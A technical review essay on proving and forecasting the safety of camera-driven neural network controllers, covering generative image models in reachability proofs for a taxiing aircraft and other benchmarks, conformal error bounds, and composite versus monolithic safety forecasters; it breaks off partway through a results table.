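Joining the networks greatly reduces the number of cases. Verification tools often divide the range of each input into pieces and check every combination. Two state variables cut into 128 pieces each give 16,384 combinations, while a tiny image of 128 pixels gives 2^128 even if each pixel's range is only cut in half. The generator also determines which pixel patterns look like a runway, which is hard to specify by hand.

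### A taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed this method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) and tried it on a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The state consists of the distance p from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. A network estimates p and θ from an 8 × 16 greyscale image taken by a wing camera, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ. The proof treats the whole chain from image to steering angle as one function, although the aircraft is not strictly image-controlled because it estimates its position as an intermediate step.

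Katz and colleagues' generator takes p, θ and two random numbers, which capture what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. They then trained a smaller, simpler network to copy the generator, because the verification tools could not handle the original. The random numbers range from −1 to 1, but the images had visible flaws at the ends of that range, so the proof uses only −0.8 to 0.8.

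The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any allowed z.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could occupy next.
4. Mark all cells beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, then mark every cell that can lead to a marked cell, and continue until nothing changes.

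Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres off the centre line and pointing parallel to it. A correct estimate gives a steering angle of −1.48 degrees. If the estimate varies between 1.5 and 2.5 metres depending on the dashes in view, the steering angle lies between −1.11 and −1.85 degrees, and step 3 has to allow for that whole range.

The unmarked cells are safe for all later times, whereas a proof that pushes one box forward covers only a fixed length of time. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges, which are 10 metres to either side of the centre line, with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outward, so it probably has too little time to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre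 line within 16 seconds and stays there.

This controller steers only once per second. Steering more often normally improves control, but ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that it made safety harder to prove. Their version of the method proved 90% of the cells safe at one command per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. At a hundred commands per second, the aircraft rolls only 5 centimetres between commands, but after each step the verifier rounds the range of possible states outward to whole cells. Even a millimetre of sideways movement can add a 17-centimetre cell, so with a hundred roundings per second the range soon extends to the edge of the runway. The zero result is therefore not evidence that the aircraft steers worse.

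ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the joined network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, so that standard tools could follow the motion continuously. This gave a safe area of 84%. They then checked the margins with two leading verification tools, which could neither prove nor disprove them in about 80% of the cells, even with one tool's time limit extended to 12 hours. In a few other cells, the tools found errors about 5% beyond the margin. Widening the margins by 10% still left 83% of the area, but much of that figure depends on unproven margins, and it applies to a network that reads only 128 pixels.

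### Removing the random input

Because z has no physical meaning, nobody knows what range it should have. A wide range enlarges the set of images and therefore the set of commands. Geng, Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped z in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (2025), so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. A revised version, titled *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, adds the braking car to the benchmarks.

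They train the generator to reduce two errors at once. With I for the true image and Î for the generated one, the loss is

average over pixels of w·(Î − I)² + λ·(h(Î) − h(I))²

The weight w is larger for pixels that matter. In the first version these are the dark pixels, because the objects in the benchmarks are darker than the background. The revised version uses a saliency weighting meant to keep images faithful where they affect control. Without such weights, a generator could score well by getting a large empty background right, even if it drew a thin pole in slightly the wrong place. The second term penalizes any difference between the controller's commands for the two images. Because this term trains the generator for one controller, an engineer who retrains the controller should at least measure the generator's errors again.

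The first version follows a set of states through both networks using star sets, which record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a bright object moves from the second pixel of a two-pixel image to the first, so that their brightnesses are p and 1 − p, with p between 0 and 1. A box records only that each brightness lies between 0 and 1. If the controller adds the two pixels, the box gives commands between 0 and 2, although the true sum is always 1. The star set stores the pair as (0, 1) + p·(1, −1), so the sum is exactly 1. A network's linear layers preserve this form exactly. At the nonlinear layers, the tool encloses the curve between straight lines, which makes the set somewhat larger than necessary. A separate tool then applies the equations of motion to the states and commands, and the cycle repeats for 20 steps.

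Geng and colleagues tested this with 96 × 96 pixel images on a cart pole, a pendulum and the mountain car, which has to get up a hill. They divided the starting states into thousands of small cells and ran 100 simulations from each cell with the benchmark's own images. They counted a cell as good if all 100 runs reached the goal. They describe the scores inconsistently, but a safety margin can only reduce the number of proofs, so the reported recall must be the share of good cells that they proved.

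| Measure | Cart pole | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cells proved with a GAN | 76% | none | 76% |
| Good cells proved without random input | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| The same, with a margin for generator error | 13% | 94% | 65% |
| 95% bound on deviation, GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| 95% bound on deviation, no random input | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

The margin in the third row comes from conformal prediction. Geng and colleagues ran the loop from the same starting states with true images and with generated images, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs at any time. They then computed a conformal bound on this distance that holds for 95% of new runs, and widened the final reachable set by that bound.

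On the cart pole, this makes the test much stricter. The pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. The deviation sums the errors in all the state variables, but its full bound of 0.093 is subtracted from the angle limit alone. The reachable set then has to stay within 0.116 radians (about 6.7 degrees) of upright, so most of the good cells fail.

Even in the remaining cells, the guarantee is weaker than 95%. The bound may fail for 5% of all starts, and those starts could lie mostly in the cells that passed. If starts are spread evenly and one bound is used for the whole grid, the passing cells on the cart pole contain at most 13% of the starts. The theorem therefore allows up to 5/13, or 38%, of the runs from those cells to fail, and more if some cells on the grid are not good. In the sampled runs, the failure rate was far lower and every cell that passed was good, but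 the theorem alone does not imply this.

The revised version omits this step. Its certificates hold only for the loop with generated images, and it lists the transfer to the real system as future work.

### Splitting undecided boxes

The revision adds action-guided splitting, a faster way to decide whether starting states are safe. When the tool cannot decide a box of states, it cuts the box into smaller ones, and the result depends a lot on which quantity it cuts. Action-guided splitting chooses the quantity that makes the later commands diverge most. A more obvious rule is to cut the quantities that affect the safety property most. On a cart pole with all four state variables uncertain, that rule almost never cuts the cart's speed, because the property barely depends on it, even though the speed determines where the cart will be in the next frames and so which commands follow.

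With 800 seconds of computing time, action-guided splitting left 8% of the cart pole's starting states undecided, compared with 27% for uniform splitting. For a car braking in a straight line, it left 56% undecided, compared with 87%. More than half of the action-guided cuts for the car divided the ranges of brake strength and the small constant deceleration, neither of which the camera can show.

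Geng and colleagues also measured where the excess in their reachable sets comes from. Depending on the benchmark, the generator and controller together caused 36% to 62% of the excess for boxes 1% as wide as the starting set, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. A more precise treatment of the equations of motion would therefore remove little of the excess for the large undecided boxes.

### When the same state gives different images

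Dropping z, the GAN's random input, loses nothing on these benchmarks, because a program draws their images and produces the same picture for the same state every time. With no real variation to represent, z only widened the sets. On a real road the light changes, so a generator that produces one image per state could at best support a proof for one kind of light. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

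Akinwande and colleagues instead keep the second input but give it a physical meaning, so that an engineer can say what its range covers. They build their model only from operations that standard verifiers can bound. On frames outside its training data, it was more accurate than several GANs, the largest of which had 130 times as many parameters. On an emergency-braking task with a GAN as the camera model, their verification procedure determined whether each state was safe, including the 38% of states that the previous best verifier had left undecided. On a colour version of the task, for which nobody had previously reported a verification result, the procedure decided over 80% of states with their own camera model, counting both safe and unsafe ones.

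### Every camera condition, most starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that is probabilistic over starting states and worst-case over camera conditions. It treats them differently because engineers can often sample typical starting states, for instance from recorded driving, but have no comparable way to sample every kind of light, weather and background.

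Call a starting state robustly safe if no sequence of camera conditions can lead to failure from it within K steps. The verifier draws N starting states at random. For each one, the verifier computes every state the robot could reach in K steps, allowing any z at each step and any image within a distance ε of a generated one. If V of the N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ

P(a random starting state is robustly safe) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

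Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states and δ = 0.05, which makes the subtracted term 0.030. Even if all 2,000 pass, the guarantee is only 97%. This limit comes more from the formula than from the data, since an exact binomial bound would give about 99.85% in the same case.

The formula also relies on the assumption that, for every state and every camera condition, some z makes the generator produce an image within ε of the real one. If this assumption is false, the reachable sets might miss states that the real robot can reach.

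They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft, lane following in a driving simulator, a simulated drone and a physical one-tenth-scale racing car in a miniature city. An earlier version by Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) included all of these tests except the drone. In each setting, they trained the controller both to perform well and to be easier to prove safe. An extra term in the loss penalizes wide safety bounds, training returns more often to starting states from which safety is hard to prove, and the horizon grows step by step. The resulting controllers had clearly higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than controllers from three other safe-training methods. One of those methods failed altogether on the drone because it tries to verify the controller for every possible image.

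Training for provability rewards the controller for behaving well on generated images, even where they may differ from real ones. A high guaranteed probability is therefore a less independent check for such a controller than for one trained without the generator.

The training data also does not reach the safety limits. In the driving simulator, the images come from positions up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre, while the limit is 1 metre. For the aircraft, the figures are 10 and 12.5 metres. A run that enters the region between these distances still counts as safe, but the generator has to extrapolate there, where the system is closest to failure.

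### Replacing the controller instead

A verifier can also leave out the images altogether. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) approximate the image controller with several small controllers that have only a few inputs. They train these with a variant of distillation, which teaches the small networks to reproduce the larger one's outputs while keeping them easy to verify. They then compute reachable sets for the small controllers and widen them by a statistical bound on the approximation error, so the result holds for the original controller with high confidence.

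The verifier then needs no generator, and the size of the image no longer affects the reachability tool. But the error bound has to cover all the variation in the images. If dusk makes the controller steer differently in the same state, no function of the state alone can reproduce both commands, so using a larger copy doesn't help. The method therefore suits controllers whose commands depend almost entirely on the state.

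### From generated images to real ones

The generator methods prove properties of the robot's behavior on generated images, but the robot receives real ones. For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues consider it unlikely that the generator ever reproduces a real image exactly, so their theorem may not cover any frame the camera takes. The result applies to real images only if the controller responds to them much as it does to similar generated ones.

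The measure of similarity was the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Recall is the share of training images for which this distance is within a chosen limit. These distances helped to compare generators. One candidate produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line, and its distances were clearly larger. A proof with that generator would have left out much of what the camera sees on the runway.

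Recall does not show that a generator is good enough. Katz and colleagues measured recall on the images used for training, which all came from one stretch of runway. The proof also does not set an acceptable distance between real and generated images. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel has turned from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by 9%. These two errors may affect the steering quite differently.

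Ma and colleagues include every image within ε of a generated one, which closes the logical gap. They checked the assumption behind ε on separate test images by searching for the random inputs z that best reproduce each image. The average error fell quickly as they raised the number of random inputs from 2 to 64. However, the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all states and conditions, and an average over test images does not provide one.

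If a verifier replaces the largest error with a bound ε that holds for nearly all frames, the chance that at least one frame exceeds ε grows with the length of the run. For example, if 99.9% of frames are within ε and the misses are independent, the probability that all frames in a 200-frame run are within ε is only 0.999^200, or about 82%.

This is why the first version of the work by Geng and colleagues compares whole runs. It uses a single number per run to account for every error in that run, measured in terms of the state, where safety is defined. I find this the most convincing reply to the objection because it requires no assumption about pixels, though it does require that new runs be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

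The calibration runs are trials of the real robot, so the verifier could simply count how many ended safely, without a generator or a proof. That count would show only how often this robot succeeds on this task. The proof also maps the starting states from which success is expected, and the same error bound can be reused for a different goal or a tighter safety limit without new runs, as long as the controller and the horizon stay the same. Whether these benefits justify the extra margin depends on the robot, since the margin removes 2 percentage points of the good cells for the mountain car and 72 for the cart pole.

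Most of the "real" images in these comparisons come from simulators. Katz and colleagues drove the aircraft from nine starting positions with simulator images and again with generated ones, and the paths looked alike. Geng and colleagues compared their generator with the benchmarks' drawing program. Only Ma and colleagues, who studied a racing car, used real photographs. They photographed the miniature city, labelled 400 images by hand with the car's state, and used them to adapt the generator from the driving simulator. The car performed well on the track, which is evidence that the controller works. It is weaker evidence for the proof, because a car can drive well even if its camera produces images very different from any the generator can produce.

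### The models these proofs still need

| Method | Motion | Camera | What the proof covers | Link to real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | known | learned from 10,000 images with states | whole cells, for all time | recall on training images |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | known | same approach | whole cells, continuous steering, margins mostly unconfirmed | none added |
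| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | known | learned from 10,000 images with states | whole cells, 20 steps in the first version | conformal bound, left out of the revision |
| Akinwande and colleagues | known | learned, with physically meaningful inputs | over 80% of states settled on colour images | accuracy on held-out frames |
| Ma and colleagues | known | learned from 20,000 images with states, or 400 for the physical car | K steps, random starting states | assumed limit ε, checked on average |
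| *Bridging Dimensions* | known | none; small controllers replace the image controller | reachable sets, with high confidence | statistical bound on the copying error |

All six methods take the transition model f as given, so they solve only half of the problem. For the taxiing aircraft, f consists of two formulas that use a constant speed and leave out wind and wheel slip. These may be accurate enough at 5 metres per second on a dry runway, but a racing car near the limit of its tyres' grip would not follow such formulas. If f is wrong, the proof fails just as it does with a wrong generator, and comparing images would not reveal the error.

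Training a generator also requires the state in which each image was taken, which nobody can supply for tasks such as handling rope. Some researchers therefore compute reachable sets in the latent state of a learned world model, which requires neither f nor a list of physical quantities.

For robots whose state can be recorded during calibration, whole-run comparison may also partly make up for the missing motion model. The counting argument behind the conformal bound holds whatever the reason the real run differs from the computed one. An engineer could therefore learn the motion model f from logged runs, compute the reachable sets with it, and use a margin that covers the errors of both the camera model and the motion model. This margin would be larger, and the cart pole results suggest that unstable robots would have the most trouble with it, because the camera model's error alone prevented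 most of the cart pole proofs.

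## Forecasting safety from recent images

The proofs that use a learned camera model still need equations of motion, because they have to cover every run that could start from a given set of states. A forecaster only estimates whether the current run will be safe k frames from now, which a network can learn from recorded images, commands and safety labels. Mao and colleagues built and compared a family of such forecasters without using the transition model f or the observation model o. Their work extends *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion about which kind of forecaster works best.

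### Two ways to build a forecaster

A monolithic forecaster predicts safety directly from images. The simplest version is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard image classifier, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 for safety k frames later. Other versions encode each image in a window of recent frames and pass the latent states to a sequence network. This can be an LSTM, which processes them in order and keeps a running memory, or a Transformer, which compares them all with each other. Training rewards only the right final answer, so the network does not have to learn how the car moves. Training also fixes the horizon, so forecasting 120 frames ahead instead of 60 requires training a new network.

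A composite forecaster splits the task into three steps:

1. An encoder compresses each recent image into a latent state.
2. A sequence network, again an LSTM or a Transformer, extends the series of latent states into the future.
3. An evaluator, which is a separate classifier, judges whether the predicted latent states are safe. In some versions a decoder first turns them back into images, and the evaluator judges those.

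The window was 15 frames long for the racing car in the conference version and 5 for the cart pole. The second step needs no safety labels, because the later images in the log supply the right answers. The drawback is that the sequence network can predict the wrong future, and the evaluator can misjudge the future it receives.

Mao and colleagues also compared two encoders. The standard one represents an image as 32 continuous numbers. The other, a VQ-VAE, represents it with codes from a fixed list that it learns during training. A single code can't drift to a value that no training image had, which may help when the network uses its own predictions as input for a long time.

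### The data behind the forecasts

For the simulated racing car, Mao and colleagues used 240,000 samples for training and three further sets of 60,000: one to correct the network's scores, one to compute error bounds, and one to measure final performance. For the cart pole, they used four sets of 90,000. Both robots ran controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The third testbed was the physical Donkey Car, whose images were labelled by hand.

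The share of safe outcomes changes with the horizon, so Mao and colleagues resampled the training data until half of the cases were safe. This stops the network from learning to predict "safe" every time, but it also distorts the scores. A score of 0.8 from a network trained on such data means odds of 4 to 1 in a population where half the cases are safe. If 95% of real cases are safe, the same evidence implies odds of 76 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. The later correction therefore has to use data with the real share of failures. In the conference version, Mao and colleagues also balanced the test data, so the scores there describe an artificial population in which half the cases fail.

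That version also compared forecasters trained on runs of one controller with forecasters trained on runs of several. The researchers expected the single-controller forecasters to be more accurate, but found no significant difference for the monolithic type. A forecaster may therefore remain accurate after a modest change of controller, at least if its training data included similar controllers.

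### Do composite forecasters win?

Mao and colleagues measure accuracy mainly with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases forecast as safe that were safe with the share of safe cases that the forecaster recognized. A perfect forecaster scores 100. They also report the false-safe rate, the share of unsafe cases that the forecaster labels safe.

Mao and colleagues tested four composite and four monolithic forecasters, and conclude that composite forecasters outperform monolithic ones, especially at long horizons. On the racing car, the best composite forecaster, a VQ-VAE with a Transformer, had F1 scores of 94.55, 89.35 and 79.03 at 60, 120 and 180 steps, compared with 88.04, 79.51 and 73.83 for the monolithic CNN. The table below gives the best result of each type in every setting.

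| Testbed and horizon | Best F1, monolithic | Best F1, composite | Lowest false-safe rate, monolithic | Lowest false-safe rate, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 25.48% | 16.75% |
| Racing car, 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 | 35.30% | 23.98% |
| Racing car, 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 | 42.80% | 34.29% |
| Cart pole, 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 5.31% | 3.09% |
| Cart pole, 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 | 22.27% | 16.92% |
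| Cart pole, 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 | 34.39% | 28.28% |
| Donkey Car, 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 24.89% | 28.87% |
| Donkey Car, 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 31.29% | 27.23% |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 38.66% | 36.71% |

The best composite forecaster has a higher F1 score than the best monolithic one in four of the nine settings, ties in four and scores lower in one. On the racing car, the advantage at long horizons comes from a single model. At 120 and 180 steps, the other three composite forecasters scored lower than all four monolithic ones, contrary to the general claim that composite forecasters do better. The four exact ties are also odd, because different networks seldom agree to two decimals. Some of these entries may be copying errors.

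The case for composite forecasters is stronger on false-safe rates, where one of them had the lowest rate in eight of nine settings. On the racing car at 120 and 180 steps, all four composite forecasters had lower rates than all four monolithic ones. The Donkey Car results are less clear. At 30 steps, every composite forecaster had a higher rate than every monolithic one, although Mao and colleagues name the Donkey Car as the example where composite forecasters do better on this measure.

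They also credit Transformers with consistent improvements, but with the standard encoder, a Transformer had a lower F1 score than an LSTM at all three horizons on the Donkey Car and at two of three on the racing car. Switching the Transformer from the standard encoder to the VQ-VAE raised its racing-car score by 9 to 13 points. The encoder explains most of the gain on the racing car, though nobody tested the VQ-VAE with an LSTM.

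In the conference version, monolithic forecasters scored clearly higher than composite ones. At 180 steps on the racing car, a monolithic LSTM scored 74.9, and a composite one whose evaluator judged decoded images scored 38.0. Mao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of predicting latent states coherently over a long time. Scores in the conference version also varied across controllers and resampled data, often by 5 points or more for the racing car. The later tables give only one number per setting, so a lead of 2 or 3 points there may mean little. The two versions suggest that the details of the encoder and the evaluator matter more than the choice between one network and three.

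At 180 steps, the best composite forecaster by F1 score labelled 35.72% of the unsafe cases safe, so a warning system based on it would give no warning before more than a third of the departures from the track. The F1 score can be high despite these misses because it rewards recognizing safe cases, which are common. The figures for 60 steps, an F1 score of 94.55 with a false-safe rate of 18.18%, are only possible if at least 61% of the test cases were safe. At that share, a forecaster that labelled every case safe would have an F1 score of 76 and a false-safe rate of 100%.

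### Judging images that no camera took

The evaluator in a composite forecaster is trained on real images but applied to predicted ones. Predicted images have blurred edges, faded colours or a distorted track, and these errors grow with the prediction horizon because each prediction builds on earlier ones. The forecaster itself therefore creates a distribution shift, even when the car is driving on a familiar track in familiar light.

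To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues labelled 500 strongly distorted predictions by hand for each testbed. For the racing car, the image evaluator's false-safe rate, the share of unsafe images it judged safe, rose from 0.42% on normal images to 52.78% on the distorted predictions. An evaluator that judges latent states instead of images did somewhat better, at 30.82%.

Their remedy adjusts the evaluator separately for each image, without any labels:

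1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example with a different contrast, a slight rotation or a sideways shift.
2. Let the evaluator score each copy, and average the scores.
3. Change the evaluator's weights by one small step that lowers the entropy of the average. Entropy is highest when the average is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1.
4. Score the image with the adjusted evaluator.

If three copies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, and the step pushes the evaluator towards scores that agree and are closer to 1. The idea is that blur and odd colours affect the copies differently, while the car's position stays visible in all of them.

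| Testbed | False-safe rate on distorted images, before | After | On normal images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 52.78% | 7.07% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Cart pole | 21.51% | 16.72% | 0.53% | 1.34% |
| Donkey Car | 18.25% | 9.15% | 2.69% | 3.21% |

The gain is large on the racing car. The smaller gain on the cart pole may have to do with the choice of image alterations. The cart pole is safe only within 6 degrees of upright, so rotating an image by a few degrees can make a safe pole look unsafe, although Mao and colleagues say that the alterations preserve the image's meaning. Sideways shifts raise a similar problem for the Donkey Car. Its camera moves with the car, so a shifted image resembles the view from another position in the lane.

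The adjustment also makes the evaluator more confident whether or not its answer is right. If the evaluator rates an unsafe image as more likely safe than unsafe, the adjustment raises that probability further. This matters little for a yes-or-no label, but a probability should stay near 0.5 when the evidence is weak, and lowering the entropy pushes it towards 0 or 1.

The labels in this test describe the predicted image, which may not match what happens to the car. If the sequence network predicts a car on the track and the real car slides off, a perfect evaluator will still classify the image as safe. A forecaster that uses an evaluator with a 7% false-safe rate can therefore have a much higher false-safe rate itself.

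### From scores to probabilities

Mao and colleagues found that the raw scores were poorly calibrated, typically too close to 0 or 1. They tried seven standard corrections on held-out data and kept whichever gave the lowest expected calibration error. For the racing car this was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency while keeping the scores in the same order. If moments with a raw score near 0.95 turned out safe 80% of the time, the corrected forecast is about 0.8.

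After this step, the calibration error was below 0.05 for all eight racing-car forecasters at every horizon. The Donkey Car forecasters were harder to calibrate, and their errors at 90 steps still ranged from 0.03 to 0.24 after correction.

A low calibration error did not always come with useful forecasts. At 180 steps on the racing car, the corrected composite LSTM had a near-perfect calibration error of 0.0007, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time. The composite forecaster with the VQ-VAE had a similarly small calibration error and a Brier score of 0.05, so by this measure it could tell many of the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

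Some of these numbers need checking against the original data. If the Brier score and the calibration error describe the same forecasts, the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error. But for the uncorrected CNN on the cart pole at 30 steps, the reported calibration error is 0.74, whose square is 0.55, and the reported Brier score is 0.19.

### How the error bounds work

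Mao and colleagues then put an interval around each forecast. They use conformal prediction, but the ordinary version doesn't fit, because it needs the error of each held-out forecast. The true probability of safety for one moment is never observed. The log only records whether the car was safe, a 1 or a 0. They therefore compare averages. With the settings that the conference version gives for the racing car, the procedure is:

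1. Divide the validation data into 10 bins with equal numbers of samples, so that each bin holds about 6,000 samples with similar forecasts.
2. Draw 1,000 samples from a bin at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Record the gap between their average forecast and the share that turned out safe.
3. Repeat this 200 times and sort the 200 gaps.
4. Take the 191st smallest gap as the bin's error bound c. The rank comes from the usual conformal rule for a 5% miss rate.

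When the robot runs, a forecast g in this bin becomes the interval from g − c to g + c. On test data, the bounds contained 96.24% of the calibration errors for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart pole and 98.52% for the Donkey Car. The average bounds were 0.09, 0.04 and 0.06, so a forecast of 0.80 for the racing car would typically become an interval from 0.71 to 0.89.

Interval widths differ a lot between forecasters. In the conference version, the intervals for the racing car at 200 steps averaged 0.017 wide for a monolithic LSTM and 0.41 for a composite one. Both have the same 95% guarantee, but the wider intervals give little information about whether the car is in danger.

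### An average over a bin, and the chance for one run

Mao and colleagues set out to find, for a single image history, an interval that contains the true probability of safety with 95% confidence. Their theorem instead concerns the average forecast and the average outcome in a fresh random sample from the bin.

The difference can be large. Suppose all forecasts in a bin are 0.70, and 70% of the samples turn out safe. The bin's average is exactly right, and the gaps in step 2 come only from random sampling. With 1,000 samples per draw, the bound is about 0.03, which gives an interval from 0.67 to 0.73. Now suppose the bin mixes moments when a slow car is certain to stay on the track with moments when a fast car is certain to leave it, and the network fails to distinguish them. The true probability of safety is 1 for 70% of the moments and 0 for the rest. The theorem still holds, even though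 the interval doesn't contain the true probability for any of these moments.

The width of the interval also depends on the number of samples in each draw in step 2, which has nothing to do with the robot. In this example, the bound is 0.09 with 100 samples, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. An analyst can make the interval as narrow as the bin's average error by using more samples per draw, without learning anything new about any one car. Mao and colleagues used 1,000 samples per draw for the racing car and 100 for the cart pole in the conference version, so the bounds for the two testbeds aren't directly comparable.

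Could a better procedure give an interval for the single case? Barber and colleagues' impossibility result for ordinary conformal prediction suggests that it could not, at least without assumptions about the data. A short argument shows that forecasting a probability runs into a similar obstacle. An exact sequence of camera images practically never occurs twice, so the log contains one outcome per history. Consider two worlds:

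- In the first world, every history leads to safety with probability 0.7.
- In the second, 70% of histories always lead to safety and 30% never do, and nothing about the images follows a pattern that reveals which.

Logs from the two worlds look the same, so an interval method that makes no assumptions must also be right in the second world, where the true probability is always 0 or 1. The logs don't show which of the two it is, so to contain the true probability in 95% of cases, the interval must stretch from 0 to 1 for at least five histories out of six. It must be equally wide in the first world, where the narrow interval around 0.7 would have been correct.

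Real images follow patterns, and similar views of a bend probably carry similar risks. A verifier who assumes a limit on how fast the risk changes between similar images can get narrower intervals for individual cases. But that assumption is a small model of f and o, and it would need its own evidence.

An operator with a hundred cars could still use the bin-level interval to estimate how many of the moments with forecasts near 0.7 will end safely, as long as the cars keep driving as they did in the validation data. The interval gives much less support to a decision about one car, and if that car starts to brake whenever its forecast is low, the braking changes which situations arise.

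### Intervals that do not widen on unfamiliar roads

Mao and colleagues write that these intervals also alert the controller when a trajectory is far from the training data, because the forecast shows more uncertainty and the intervals widen. However, the procedure computes each bin's bound once, before the robot runs, so an unfamiliar image gets a wider interval only if the network's forecast happens to land in a bin with a larger bound. If the network is confidently wrong, the forecast lands in the top bin and gets the same bound as a familiar image in that bin.

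The same laboratory has since tested whether a forecaster's confidence reacts to unfamiliar conditions. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN on normal drives of a physical Donkey Car, then introduced darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle, and processing delays. They scored how well the network's confidence separated normal images from those recorded under the new conditions. The score was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The network was about as confident in the dark as in the light, so the mechanism meant to widen the intervals would hardly have worked on this car.

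The forecasts also got worse under the four new conditions. On the same scale, the network's score for separating future safe moments from unsafe ones fell from 0.94 under normal conditions to between 0.68 and 0.77. For forecasts 50 frames ahead in the dark, it fell to 0.55. Corrections fitted on normal data helped little. Across the four conditions, a standard correction reduced the calibration error only from 0.27 to 0.22.

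The 2026 method treats an autoencoder's error in reproducing the current images, which other researchers use to trigger alarms, as evidence that the images are unfamiliar. The larger the error, the more the method moves the forecast towards 0.5. For instance, it might lower a forecast of 0.95 to 0.81. It also averages the forecasts for the original image and eight slightly altered copies. Together these steps reduced the calibration error to 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method.

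That is an improvement over the other corrections, but the test conditions favour pulling forecasts towards 0.5. Between 43% and 71% of the frames in the four shifted datasets were safe. If the same shares hold for the moments being forecast, a forecaster that always outputs 0.5 would have an average calibration error of about 0.11 on these data. On a road where 99% of moments are safe even at dusk, pulling forecasts towards 0.5 would make them worse. It can also make forecasts less cautious, for example by raising a forecast of 0.05, a clear warning, to something like 0.19.

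Mao and colleagues leave conformal guarantees for this method to future work. Such a guarantee would have to hold in conditions missing from the calibration data, where exchangeability fails.

### Are the samples independent?

The counting argument behind the bounds also needs independent samples. Mao and colleagues say that each sample comes from its own independent trajectory. But the 420,000 samples in the racing-car datasets would then require as many separate runs, and the Donkey Car data would require thousands of separate drives with a physical car. In describing the experiments, they say only that they partitioned each testbed's data at random, which suggests that many samples are overlapping stretches of the same runs.

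The 2026 study divides its data more carefully. It has 25 normal drives of 500 to 1,000 frames each, and it assigns whole drives to training, calibration or testing. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so dividing by frame would put near-copies of the test images into the training set.

If the earlier datasets mix frames from the same runs, test scores are too high, because the network has already seen almost the same images with the same outcomes. The error bounds are also too narrow. Suppose the 6,000 samples in a bin come from only 60 runs, each contributing 100 frames with the same outcome. The bin then holds 60 independent outcomes. If 70% of them are safe, the share in another 60 runs could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower, but the procedure would still give a bound of about 3 points, because it draws from the 6,000 samples as if they were independent.

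If the test frames come from the same runs as the validation frames, the reported coverage of 96% or more wouldn't reveal the problem, because both sets share the peculiarities of those runs and will give similar results. A convincing check would calibrate on some runs and test on others, preferably from another day.

Even with fully independent runs, the theorem strictly covers only new draws from the validation data already collected. This limitation matters little with 6,000 independent samples in a bin, because the bin's average would be within about 1 percentage point of the true average. It matters more for the Donkey Car, which has far less data.

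### Forecasting without training data

Most of the effort so far has gone into collecting and labelling runs. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, tried to avoid this work by using large general-purpose networks that other organizations had already trained. "Zero-shot" means the forecaster is not trained on the task itself.

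The system first divides each image into objects with the Segment Anything Model, then computes each object's centre and drops objects that never move. It puts the remaining objects' positions from the last few frames and the robot's commands into a text prompt, from which a language model predicts the positions at the next step. To forecast further ahead, the system moves the objects' pixels to their predicted positions and passes the new image to the controller, which supplies the next command.

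Because the latent state consists of positions, an engineer can write the safety test as a formula instead of training an evaluator, which avoids one problem of ordinary world models. For the cart pole, safe meant a lean of less than 45 degrees, a much looser limit than the 6 degrees in the other experiments. For a simulated lunar lander, it meant staying within a horizontal range. A run counted as safe only if it met the condition at every step up to the horizon, which is stricter than a test at one future moment.

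The results were very uneven. On the lander, with four input frames and a horizon of 60 steps:

| Forecaster | F1 | False-safe rate |
|---|---|---|
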